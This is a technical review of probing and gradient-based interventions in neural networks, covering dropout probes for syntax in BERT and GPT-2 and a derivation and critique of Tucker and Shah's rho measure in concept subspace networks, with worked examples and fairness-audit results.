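Damage to z alone seems unlikely to explain the larger effects. An edit that spreads over more numbers may well disturb the network more, but the researchers measured the difference between edits towards two opposite parses. General damage should affect both edits about equally, rather than favour the answer that matches each parse.

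Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better parsing can't explain why dropout probes were better for editing. A researcher who chose the most accurate probe would have chosen the wrong one for editing.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, acted on this by training two sets of probes, one without dropout to read the parse and one with α = 0.4 to edit it. They worked with GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it. After "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left, or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Editing layer 2 of the smaller of their two GPT-2 models towards the second parse made matching continuations about eight times as likely on average. (They equate this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits. Three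 nats would be a factor of 20.)

Only one of their three probe designs worked on GPT-2. It passes the vectors of two words through a small network and predicts the next step a parser would take. A design based on tree distances, the kind that had succeeded on BERT, did not change GPT-2's predictions in the expected way. If they had tried only that design, they might have concluded that GPT-2 does not use the parse.

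### Supplying the correct parse

If the question-answering model uses syntax, giving it the right parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this on 288 questions such as "What was green?", asked about "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green". The answer must be the keys, because "were" needs a plural noun. They generated the correct tree from the sentence's template, used a distance probe to edit the layer 4 representation towards that tree, and then had the model answer.

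The edits improved the answers, and probes with more dropout usually helped more. But the highest dropout rates did worse when the edit continued to the lowest loss, perhaps because the edited vectors had become unlike any the model normally produces.

Dropout appears to help only modestly on the smaller validation set that the researchers used to choose the layer. The best share of exactly correct answers was 62.5% without dropout and 65.6% with it. The scores change in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests that the set has about 64 questions and that the two results differ by two answers.

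The improvement shows that the model's later layers can use a correct parse when they receive one, but, as with the LSTM, it doesn't mean that the model became better at grammar.

### A null result that survived

Dropout probes did not find an effect in every case. The researchers also tested two inference models, which decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One was trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and the other on MNLI plus HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. A typical test pair was "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". The second sentence follows only if "which are green" describes the keys.

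Both models always predicted that it followed, and no edit through a distance probe shifted the probabilities by more than 1%, at any dropout rate from 0 to 0.9. Supplying the correct parse for 486 pairs from HANS also made no significant difference. The model trained on HANS was already 99% accurate on these pairs, so it had little room to improve. The other model's failure to improve is more informative, because it was right only half the time, as a result of always making the same prediction.

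This is better evidence of a true null than the 2021 result, since the same kind of probe had revealed effects in two other models. It could still be wrong in at least two ways.

If the models were extremely confident, an edit could have changed their log-odds a good deal, say from 7 to 5, without shifting the probabilities by even one percentage point. The researchers reported that the models always chose the same answer, but not how confident the models were, so we can't tell whether this happened.

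The edits also changed only the first sentence's vectors. By layer 4, for example, the second sentence's vectors already contain information from the first and could include their own copy of its parse. Dropout makes a probe use every copy in the vectors it reads, but not copies in other vectors. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that if deleting information from a network doesn't change its performance, the network may have another way to get the answer.

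### Telling a probe's zero from the network's

An edit may have no effect because of the probe rather than the network. Researchers who delete information instead of replacing it have the same problem, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) proposes a test for it that takes little compute. Researchers delete the direction that a probe uses, then train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still there, and the network's unchanged performance doesn't show whether the network needs that information.

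Jiang tried this on small networks trained to track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. On this task and one about reordering three objects, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Fresh probes then matched the original probes' accuracy. In one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it.

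Jiang then kept deleting directions and training new probes until no new probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. This removed between 78% and 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed no more than 4%, so the networks had depended on the information all along.

In one training run, however, deleting 23 directions left a newly trained probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the network still solved the task. The lack of effect in this run is much more likely to reflect the network itself than incomplete deletion. But it shows only that the network didn't need information a linear probe could read at that layer. Jiang notes that information in a nonlinear form could survive the deletions.

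Independently trained probes like those of Canby and colleagues can also check whether a gradient edit missed a copy. In the two-copy example, a probe that reads z₁ would still output the "was" tree, revealing the missed copy. A probe that reads z₂ would not reveal it, so it helps to use several.

### Syntax probes on newer models

Later work supports the finding that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what a network does. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained syntax probes on 32 language models and compared the probes' accuracy with how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. With all the grammar tests combined, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. They also checked whether a probe found the link in the syntax tree that mattered for a particular sentence pair. In three of four difficult test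 sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong only about 40 to 60% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues did not edit any vectors, so their results can't show that models ignore syntax. They accurately describe the effects of the 2021 edits as not robust across models or probes, but the dropout experiments traced much of that variation to the probes.

Two studies from 2026 use depth and distance probes on recent models but intervene differently. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find paths through small trees of numbered nodes. Distance probes trained on shallow trees still worked well on deeper ones, but the depth probes' correlation with true depth fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers suggest that a model can judge distance by comparing two nodes, but must keep track of the root to judge depth. This is one reason distance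 might be easier to work with, although in BERT the difference had come mostly from the probes.

Deleting the directions that these probes used made a 14-billion-parameter model much worse at the task. The researchers also found a trade-off like the one with dropout. Probes that read more dimensions of the model's vectors predicted the tree better, but deleting their directions harmed the model's answers less.

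Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, applied distance probes to 13 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They replaced the vector of a verb such as "think" with that of a verb such as "expect", which takes a different kind of clause, and the probes' distances between later words changed. This shows that information in the verb's vector affects later representations. The experiment does not show whether that information also affects the models' output, because Chen and Chin measured the effect only with probes.

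Hanna and Mueller (2024) report a newer counterpart to the question-answering result in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They split the inner vectors of two models into thousands of features and looked for those that influence the predicted next word in ambiguous sentences. Many of these features tracked grammatical roles such as subject and object, and changing them reversed a model's preferred reading.

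They then asked one of the models, Gemma 2, questions about completed sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, they asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. He had not, because the sentence means that the boy who was given chicken smiled. Gemma 2 answered 71 to 83% of such questions correctly, but the features that mattered for its answers barely overlapped with those that had guided its next-word predictions. Changing the features that had guided its predictions also had little effect on the answers.

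This resembles the 2021 null result and calls for the same caution, because the experiment tested features chosen for their effect on the next word, and Gemma 2 may store the parse in other features when it answers questions. Hanna and Mueller searched the features that influenced the answers and found mostly ones that promote "yes" or "no", but they say they can't rule out that some features store the parse.

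## The measure ρ: definition, derivation and a worked example

The experiments on BERT tested whether an edit to the parse shifted the model's output. They did not measure how closely a network links two attributes. The size of the shift is a poor measure of that link, because a larger edit usually produces a larger shift. *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, reports that steering a language model towards sadness also changes its belief in anger, and that the effects vary with the strength of the steering. A rise of five percentage points in the belief in anger could come from a small edit if the two emotions overlap heavily, or from a large edit if they barely overlap. Tucker and Shah's ρ distinguishes these cases by dividing the change in belief about the observed attribute by the change in belief about the target attribute.

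### The concept subspace network

Tucker and Shah defined ρ for a network they had designed, the concept subspace network (CSN), which has an encoder that turns an input into z and a set of prototypes for each attribute. A decoder reconstructs the input from z during training but plays no part in ρ. In the credit networks, age and credit risk each have two prototypes. Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, so that the encodings of applicants over 25 tend to be nearer the "over 25" prototype than the other age prototype.

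Beliefs come from a softmax over the negative squared distances from z to an attribute's prototypes:

belief in value i = exp(−‖z − pᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − pⱼ‖²)

If a value has several prototypes, the network adds up their probabilities.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) had already used this formula in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* to classify images from a handful of examples, although their prototypes were averages of the encoded examples. They showed that the readout is linear for any number of prototypes. Apart from a term that all the prototypes share, the score for prototype i is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, with weights 2pᵢ, plus the constant −pᵢ·pᵢ.

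The prototypes for an attribute also define its concept subspace, the smallest flat surface that passes through all of them. Two prototypes define a line, three usually define a plane, and k usually define a surface with k − 1 dimensions. Moving z at right angles to this surface changes its squared distance to every prototype by the same amount, so the belief stays the same. The network can therefore replace z with the nearest point on the surface before measuring distances, and Tucker and Shah prefer to describe the classification this way.

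Tucker and Shah summarise the angle between two concept subspaces in a number they call alignment, a. They take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the directions in each subspace, compute the cosine of the angle between every vector in one set and every vector in the other, square the cosines and average them. If the sets contain m vectors qᵢ and n vectors rⱼ, then

a = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢ·rⱼ)²

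For two lines at an angle θ, this is cos²θ, which is 0 for perpendicular lines, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 for parallel lines. The training penalty that made age and credit risk perpendicular was *a* itself, multiplied by a positive weight. A negative weight pushes subspaces towards parallel.

The paper gives the range of a as 0 to 1, but a can reach 1 only when both subspaces are lines. If two planes coincide and the same two orthogonal vectors span both, two of the four cosines are 1 and the other two are 0, so a is 0.5, the same as for two lines at 45 degrees. In general, a can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of m and n. For an attribute with eight values and another with two, the maximum is usually 1/7. This limit doesn't matter for age and credit risk, because both subspaces are lines, but it makes values of a hard to compare between tasks.

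### The definition as printed

Tucker and Shah number the two attributes 0 and 1 and define ρ in an appendix. With their symbols kept and the steps put into words, the definition is:

```
1  z   = encoder(x)
2  y₀  = belief about attribute 0 at z
   y₁  = belief about attribute 1 at z
3  z'  = z + gradient of loss(y₀, y₀*)
4  y₀' = belief about attribute 0 at z'
   y₁' = belief about attribute 1 at z'
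5  ρ   = (y₀ − y₀') / (y₁ − y₁')
```

Here y₀* is the true label for attribute 0. Attribute 0 is the target attribute because the edit follows its loss, and attribute 1 is the observed attribute.

The fraction in line 5 is almost certainly inverted. It divides the change in the target attribute by the change in the observed attribute. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the observed belief doesn't change, so the formula divides by zero. But Tucker and Shah report a ρ of 0 for networks with perpendicular subspaces, and they explain that ρ = 0 means the credit prediction doesn't respond to changes in belief about age. In their artificial weather task, they also interpret a ρ of about 0.7 to mean that raising the probability of sun by 1% raises the probability of warmth by 0.7%, whereas line 5 would give 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

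The mistake could be in line 5 itself, or line 3 could name the wrong attribute's loss. Correcting either one gives the same measure:

ρ = (change in belief about the observed attribute) / (change in belief about the target attribute)

The edit in line 3 is also underspecified, because it adds the whole gradient to z with no step size. This single step differs from the 2021 procedure that inspired it, in which Tucker and colleagues made thousands of tiny updates. The step's length also varies between inputs. For an attribute with two prototypes a distance D apart, the gradient has length 2D(1 − p), where p is the belief in the true label. The edit therefore moves an applicant's z 50 times as far when p is 0.5 as when p is 0.99.

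The plus sign in line 3 raises the loss, so the network becomes less confident in the applicant's true age group. The edits to BERT instead subtracted the gradient of the loss for a label the researchers had chosen. When an attribute has only two values, moving away from one is the same as moving towards the other, so the plus sign is reasonable. For a small step, the sign doesn't affect ρ, because reversing the step reverses both changes and leaves their ratio the same.

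The choice of edit matters more when the target attribute has three or more values. Let m be the average of the attribute's prototypes, weighted by the current beliefs. The gradient of the loss for label y is −2(p_y − m), so line 3 moves z away from the true prototype and towards a blend of the others. Subtracting the gradient for a chosen label would instead move z towards that label's prototype. The two edits generally move z in different directions and can give different values of ρ.

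Line 5 has a further problem when an attribute has more than two values, because the belief about it is then a list of probabilities, and dividing one list by another has no standard meaning. One could use only the probability of the true label, or the total probability that moves between values, but Tucker and Shah don't specify a rule. They nevertheless report ρ for a task whose two attributes were which of eight people was reaching for a bolt hole and which of eight holes that person was reaching for.

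Even with two values, the sign of ρ can depend on which value's probability is recorded. Suppose the direction for "over 25" lies at 45 degrees to the direction for "good credit". If y₀ and y₁ are always the probabilities of "over 25" and "good credit", ρ is positive for every applicant. If they are instead the probabilities of each applicant's true labels, ρ is negative for a young applicant with good credit and for an older one with bad credit. The average over all applicants could then be near 0 even though the two subspaces are far from perpendicular.

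Finally, Tucker and Shah describe ρ as a mean, but line 5 gives a value for a single input. They may have computed ρ for each input and averaged the results, or averaged the changes before dividing.

### Deriving ρ for two prototypes

Tucker and Shah don't give a formula that connects ρ to the positions of the prototypes. The derivation below uses only their definition of belief and the corrected ratio.

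Suppose an attribute has two prototypes, p₁ and p₂. Let D be the distance between them and u the vector of length 1 that points from p₂ to p₁. With Snell and colleagues' weights and constants, the difference between the two scores is

2(p₁ − p₂)·z − p₁·p₁ + p₂·p₂ = 2D u·z + c

where c is a constant. This difference is the log-odds of the first value, so the belief in that value is

p = σ(2D u·z + c), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

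A gradient edit aimed at the target attribute moves z some distance s along u_tar, that attribute's direction. The log-odds of the target attribute change by 2D_tar s. Only the part of the movement that lies along u_obs affects the observed attribute, so its log-odds change by 2D_obs s cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Dividing the second change by the first gives

log-odds ratio = cos θ × (D_obs/D_tar)

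The step length s has cancelled, so this holds for long steps as well as short ones.

Converting to probabilities requires the slope of σ, which is p(1 − p). For a small step, the change in a belief is approximately p(1 − p) times the change in its log-odds. Therefore

ρ = cos θ × (D_obs/D_tar) × [p_obs(1 − p_obs)] / [p_tar(1 − p_tar)]

The factor cos θ is the only one that measures the overlap between the two directions. The ratio D_obs/D_tar appears because a belief changes faster when its prototypes are further apart. The last factor depends on how confident the network was about this input before the edit.

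### A worked example

Suppose z has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. The prototype for "over 25" is at (0.5, 0) and the one for "not over 25" is at (−0.5, 0). They are 1 apart, and the log-odds of "over 25" are 2z₁. The prototype for good credit is at (0.354, 0.354) and the one for bad credit is at (−0.354, −0.354). These are also 1 apart, and the line through them is at 45 degrees to the line through the age prototypes. The log-odds of good credit are 1.414(z₁ + z₂).

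The first applicant is at z = (0, 0), where both beliefs are 0.5. Moving z to (0.1, 0) raises the log-odds of "over 25" from 0 to 0.2 and the belief from 0.500 to 0.550. It also raises the log-odds of good credit from 0 to 0.141 and that belief from 0.500 to 0.535. So ρ is 0.0353/0.0498 = 0.71, which is the cosine of 45 degrees.

The second applicant is at z = (0, 1.554), where the belief in "over 25" is again 0.5 but the belief in good credit is 0.9. The same step changes the belief in "over 25" by the same amount and again adds 0.141 to the log-odds of good credit. But the belief in good credit rises only from 0.900 to 0.912, so ρ is 0.0120/0.0498 = 0.24 (0.25 for a very small step). The prototypes and the 45-degree angle between the lines haven't changed.

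The formula gives these values for very small steps, with the edit aimed first at age and then at credit:

| Belief in "over 25" | Belief in good credit | ρ when editing age | ρ when editing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 17.9 | 0.028 |

The log-odds ratio is 0.71 in every row and in both directions. An auditor who looked only at ρ could conclude that age hardly affects credit for the applicant in the second row but affects it enormously for the applicant in the last row, even though the same two lines produced both results.

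### Editing in the other direction

The measure ρ is also not symmetric. For the second applicant in the table, an edit to age gives 0.25 and an edit to credit gives 1.96. The difference comes entirely from the slopes, because the angle between the two directions is the same whichever attribute one edits. It is not evidence that the network's belief about age depends on credit much more than the other way round, since in a CSN neither readout feeds into the other.

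Unequal spacing produces a similar asymmetry. If the credit prototypes were 2 apart instead of 1, with both beliefs at 0.5, editing age would give a ρ of 1.41 and editing credit would give 0.35. The value of 1.41 also shows that ρ, unlike a correlation coefficient, isn't limited to the range from −1 to 1. Taking log-odds doesn't remove the asymmetry, because the formula still contains D_obs/D_tar.

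Multiplying the values of ρ for the two directions cancels both the slopes and the spacings:

ρ(age → credit) × ρ(credit → age) = cos²θ = a

In the table, the product of the two ρ values is 0.5 in every row, apart from rounding. The same relationship holds in ordinary regression, where the slope for predicting y from x times the slope for predicting x from y equals the squared correlation. Each ρ behaves like one of these slopes, and the square root of their product behaves like the size of the correlation. To measure only the overlap between two attributes, one can therefore run the edit in both directions and take this square root.

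If the spacings and the slopes match, the two values of ρ are equal and have magnitude √a. Their sign can't be recovered from a, because a depends on the square of the cosine. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" reverses the sign of ρ but leaves a unchanged.

The relationship ρ = √a also helps correct the notation in the weather experiment. Tucker and Shah wanted the networks to learn a chosen value of ρ, which they called ρ*, so they added the penalty (a − √ρ*)² to the training loss and set √ρ* to 0.5. Taken literally, this makes ρ* 0.25. But an alignment of 0.5 means an angle of 45 degrees and a cosine of 0.71, and they expected a ρ of about 0.7. The networks averaged 0.72. The penalty should therefore contain the square of ρ*, not its square root. The experiment still makes sense because 0.5 was the right target for the alignment.

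### Long steps and saturated beliefs

The formula for ρ assumes a small step, but the printed definition doesn't guarantee one. In the example with both beliefs at 0.5, the gradient of the age loss has length 1. Adding or subtracting all of it changes the log-odds of age by 2 and of credit by 1.41, which gives a ρ of 0.80 instead of 0.71.

If both pairs of prototypes are 2 apart instead of 1, the gradient is twice as long and each readout is twice as steep, so the full step changes the log-odds of age by 8 and those of credit by 5.66. Both beliefs end up within half a percentage point of 0 or 1, and ρ is 0.99. With the lines at 80 degrees, ρ is 0.60, although the cosine is only 0.17. When both beliefs start at 0.5, a long enough step pushes them close to 0 or 1, and the size of ρ close to 1, at any angle except exactly 90 degrees.

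When the subspaces are exactly perpendicular, ρ is 0 for any step length, spacing and starting belief, provided that the target belief changes at all. A reported value of 0 for perpendicular subspaces is therefore much easier to interpret than a value such as 0.2, which could come from many combinations of angle, spacing, confidence and step length.

Saturated beliefs, those very close to 0 or 1, are a problem even when the step is small. If the target belief is saturated, the denominator of ρ is close to zero, so tiny differences in confidence change ρ greatly. At 45 degrees with equal spacing and an observed belief of 0.5, ρ is 17.9 when the target belief is 0.99 and about 177 when it is 0.999, though few people would care about the difference between those two levels of confidence in someone's age.

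The choice of average then matters. When the edit targets age, the applicants in the first and last rows of the table have ρ values of 0.71 and 17.9. Suppose both are actually over 25.

- Averaging the two ratios gives 9.3.
- Moving both applicants the same small distance, averaging the changes and then dividing gives 1.36.
- Moving each applicant by the same small fraction of their own gradient, averaging the changes and then dividing gives 0.72. The confident applicant has a very short gradient and so hardly counts.

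All three are reasonable readings of "the mean change in belief for one attribute divided by the change for another", so a published value of ρ is hard to reproduce or compare without the averaging rule. Averaging the log-odds ratios would avoid the problem, because both applicants have the same ratio.

### Probability or log-odds

The same problem arises in other interventions on language models, such as activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that a component that adds 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The guide recommends trying several measures but describes the difference between two words' scores as the most reliable. When only two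 answers are possible, that difference is the log-odds.

The choice can change which part of a model looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that patched GPT-2 XL at different words in the prompt to study how it recalls facts. The researchers used a ratio to express how strongly the effect was concentrated on the end of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probabilities and 1.22 when they measured score differences. With a second method of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

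The readouts in a CSN are linear, but a language model's later layers are not, so it is less obvious that log-odds should behave well there. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions, and also moved the model's activations along a direction for that persona.

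The probability that the model answered in character followed an S-shaped curve as the examples accumulated, and a steering vector shifted the curve sideways. Bigelow and colleagues could explain both effects by assuming that the examples and the steering each add an amount to the log-odds. The predictions of this additive model had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities at steering strengths it had not been fitted to. This supports using log-odds beyond prototype networks, at least for moderate steering along a fixed direction.

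*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified mathematical model of a language model. Steering with strength α multiplies each word's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is larger for words that are more likely in texts expressing the concept than in texts that don't. The log-odds between any two words therefore change in proportion to α, while their probabilities level off.

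The factor p(1 − p) also has a counterpart in large models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied how much a small edit changes the total probability P of the words that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They wrote the effect as a product of three quantities:

- Capacity is how much the edit changes the model's output scores in general.
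- Responsiveness is how easily P can change in the current context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is largest at P = 0.5 and falls to zero as P approaches 0 or 1.
- Alignment is how well the changes in scores favour the concept's words over others. Despite the name, it is not Tucker and Shah's a.

If there are only two possible outputs, capacity contains another factor of √(P(1 − P)), and the product reduces to P(1 − P) times the change in log-odds, as in the derivation of ρ. Shafran and Geva found that low responsiveness reduced the effect of edits by 95% across 50 concepts and four families of language models. Starting beliefs therefore have a large influence in practice, and we should expect them to affect any ratio of probabilities measured in a language model.

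The probability version of ρ is still useful because it measures how much the prediction changes for a particular applicant. Suppose an edit to age lowers the log-odds of good credit by 0.69. This could take the belief in good credit from 0.999 to 0.998, which would hardly matter to a lender, or from 0.55 to 0.38, which could change the decision. The log-odds ratio, which measures how the network represents the two attributes, is the same in both cases, but the probability ratio differs.

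Log-odds have their own weakness, which the activation-patching guide also notes. An edit that merely damages a model tends to make its output less certain, which can change the log-odds a great deal if the original prediction was confident. In a language model, this change could be mistaken for a link between the two attributes. Such damage can't occur between the edit and the prediction in a CSN, because the readouts act directly on z.

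In a fairness audit, ρ is most misleading when it is small because the network is confident in its credit prediction. Suppose the lines for age and credit are at 45 degrees with equal spacing, the belief in "over 25" is 0.5, and the belief in good credit is 0.999. Then ρ is only 0.003, which rounds to 0.00, the same as for perpendicular lines. The log-odds ratio is still 0.71, so the same edit would change the credit belief more for an applicant whose credit prediction is less certain.

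## What ρ showed in trained classifiers

Tucker and Shah measured ρ in four tasks: predicting credit risk, income, the target of a reaching hand, and the weather in an artificial world. Their definition doesn't specify the step length or the averaging rule, so a ρ of zero or a large difference between networks is easier to interpret than the exact size of ρ.

### Credit risk and age

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants. Tucker and Shah trained CSNs on it with two penalties, then removed one or both to see what each contributed, using 20 networks per combination. The alignment penalty makes the lines for age and credit risk perpendicular. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty pushes the part of z that lies off each attribute's line towards the same bell-shaped distribution around every prototype.

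| Penalties | ρ | Disparate impact | Demographic disparity | Credit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and KL | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Alignment only | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| KL only | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The two fairness measures compare how often a classifier makes a chosen "positive" prediction for each group. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines disparate impact as the lower rate divided by the higher, so 1 is perfectly fair. If a bank's model grants loans to 40% of women and 80% of men, its disparate impact is 0.5. Tucker and Shah take the other measure, demographic disparity, from *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019). It adds up the distances between each group's rate and the overall rate, so 0 is perfectly fair. For two groups, this sum equals the gap between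 their rates, which is 0.4 for the bank's model.

The alignment penalty brought ρ to 0, as the geometry requires, but the networks still treated the two age groups differently. With both penalties, disparate impact was 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.64 of networks with neither. This improvement is uncertain. Tucker and Shah report that every standard error is below 0.02, but their appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.12 for disparate impact in the networks with both penalties. With 20 networks, the standard error is therefore 0.027. If the other networks varied as much, the improvement of 0.06 is only about one and a half times its standard error.

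ρ can be 0 while the gap remains. Suppose the age line runs along z₁ and the credit line along z₂, with log-odds of good credit equal to 2z₂. The encoder might place most applicants over 25 near z₂ = 1 and most younger ones near z₂ = 0, because the older applicants have longer work histories. The classifier's typical belief in good credit is then 0.88 for the older group and 0.50 for the younger. An edit to age moves z only along z₁, so neither belief changes and ρ is 0. The gap comes from where the encoder places applicants, which ρ does not measure.

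The alignment penalty achieves what Tucker and Shah call causal independence, meaning that changing the network's belief about age doesn't change its belief about credit. Distributional independence, a separate property, requires the credit predictions to have the same distribution in both age groups. Tucker and Shah attribute it to the two penalties together.

The reasoning holds if the penalties work perfectly. When the two lines are perpendicular, an applicant's position along the age line depends only on the part of z that is off the credit line. The KL penalty then pushes applicants near "good credit" and applicants near "bad credit" towards the same distribution of positions along the age line, which would make age and credit independent in z. When the lines aren't perpendicular, part of each applicant's position along the age line comes from their position along the credit line, and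 the KL penalty can't remove that part.

Adding the KL penalty to the alignment penalty raised disparate impact from 0.69 to 0.70 and lowered demographic disparity from 0.11 to 0.10. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and neither score is close to that of an independent classifier. Networks trained with only the KL penalty had the highest ρ in the table, yet they scored slightly better on both fairness measures than networks trained with no penalty. Ranking networks by ρ can therefore give a different order from ranking them by group fairness.

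The age line may also not have represented age well in the networks with ρ = 0. Tucker and Shah trained a linear classifier to predict age group from z in the fully penalised networks. It was right 81% of the time, the same as always guessing the larger group. They count this as a success, because z should not reveal age in a fair network. But the network's own age readout is also linear, so it probably did little better. If position along the age line hardly tracks age, moving z along it shows little about how age affects the credit prediction.

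Accuracy is a coarse test when 81% of people are in one group, so the readout may still have given somewhat higher probabilities to older applicants. Tucker and Shah don't report this accuracy for networks without the penalties. The penalties may have removed the information about age, or the records may never have contained enough of it to predict age better than guessing.

### Which prediction counts as positive

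The reported fairness scores, unlike ρ, also depend on which class is counted as positive. For the German networks trained with both penalties, the two groups' positive rates differ by 0.10 and have a ratio (the disparate impact) of 0.70, which implies rates of roughly 33% and 23%. About 70% of the applicants in the data are good risks, so the positive class was almost certainly bad credit. If good credit were counted as positive instead, the same networks would have positive rates of 67% and 77% and a disparate impact of about 0.87.

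This choice explains why, in Tucker and Shah's comparison, their version of Jiang and colleagues' method had the best demographic disparity on the German data (0.02) but the worst disparate impact (0.33). A classifier that predicts bad credit for 3% of one group and 1% of the other gets these scores, although it treats almost everyone alike.

The choice appears to have been the opposite on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year without letting their sex influence the prediction. CSNs with both penalties had a disparate impact of 0.83 and a demographic disparity of 0.16, which imply positive prediction rates of about 94% for one sex and 78% for the other. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000, so the positive prediction was presumably a low income. If so, the networks predicted a high income for about 6%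 of one sex and 22% of the other, which is a disparate impact of roughly 0.3.

Tucker and Shah do not report ρ for these Adult networks. If the alignment penalty worked as it did on the German data, ρ was close to 0 despite this large gap.

### Conflicting figures

An appendix reports a separate run of ten networks per dataset with both penalties switched off. The mean ρ was 0.20 for the German data and 0.23 for Adult. The main table for the German data gives 0.13 for the same condition.

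Random variation between networks could explain the difference of 0.07, though the variation would have to be unusually large. The value could also have been mixed up with that of the KL-only networks, whose ρ was also 0.20. The appendix contains at least one similar mistake. It almost certainly swaps two accuracies, giving 85% for German and 74% for Adult, when everywhere else the German networks score 72 to 75% and the comparable Adult networks 85%. Swapping the two ρ values as well would make the German figure 0.23, which is even further from 0.13.

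All of these values are positive and well below 1. They support the claim that networks without the alignment penalty link the protected attribute to the prediction, but they don't support a precise estimate of how strong that link is.

### Who is reaching, and where

The third experiment used recordings of eight volunteers placing bolts in a row of eight holes. A network had to predict which hole a volunteer was reaching for, based on one second of their hand movements. Such predictions could help a robot avoid hitting a person. But a network trained without safeguards could also identify the volunteer more than 60% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

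Tucker and Shah therefore gave the CSN separate prototypes for the eight holes and the eight volunteers, and penalised overlap between the two subspaces. In a third version, they added two prototypes for the left and right halves of the row and trained their subspace to be parallel to the one for the holes. They trained ten networks of each version.

| Version | Accuracy for the hole | ρ | Disparate impact | Demographic disparity | Average cost of an error |
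|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 81% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Hole perpendicular to volunteer | 41% | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Same, with left and right added | 55% | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 2.4 |

In this task the fairness measures improved clearly as ρ fell, but the accuracy for the hole halved. Eight prototypes span at most seven dimensions, so the two subspaces need at most 14, and z had 32. Lack of room in z therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy. The volunteers may have moved so differently that the network couldn't predict the hole without information about who was reaching. The KL penalty, which was weighted four times as heavily as in the German experiment, may also have disturbed the encodings. Tucker and Shah did not test the two penalties separately on this task.

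Adding left and right recovered 14 of the lost 40 percentage points and made the remaining errors milder. An error counts as 2 if it confuses two holes on the same side and 4 if it confuses holes on opposite sides. The average without left and right was 2.8, so 40% of the errors were on the wrong side. Adding left and right reduced that share to 20%.

A small ρ means that changing the network's belief about who is reaching hardly affects its belief about where. Tucker and Shah describe the final network as preserving privacy, which a small ρ can't establish. Someone with access to z might still be able to identify the volunteer, particularly as the training also rewarded the network for identifying people. The paper doesn't report how accurately the constrained networks, or a probe, could do this. Others can't easily check, because Tucker's code release leaves out the bolt data, which came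 from a human study.

### Training towards a chosen ρ

In the weather experiment, rainy days were always cold and sunny days were always hot. Each day had a temperature and a precipitation value between 0 and 1. Temperature was below 0.2 on cold days and above 0.8 on hot days, and precipitation was below 0.2 on sunny days and above 0.8 on rainy days. The networks received both values with a little random noise added and had to predict both attributes. Their z had only two numbers, so it is easy to picture.

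Tucker and Shah trained ten networks with a penalty for any departure from an alignment of 0.5, or 45 degrees. That alignment should give a ρ of about 0.7, and the mean ρ was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.14. They say that other targets gave similar results, without listing them, and that networks trained without the penalty learned arbitrary relationships.

Two attributes can be perfectly correlated in the training data without ρ being 1. Suppose the encoder puts all hot, sunny days near (1, 1) and all cold, rainy days near (−1, −1). One network could predict temperature from z₁ and rain from z₂, so its two lines are perpendicular and its ρ is 0. Another could predict both attributes from the sum z₁ + z₂, so its lines are parallel and its ρ is 1 if the spacing and confidence match. Both networks classify every day correctly. Only a cold, sunny day or a hot, rainy one could distinguish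 them, and the data contain neither.

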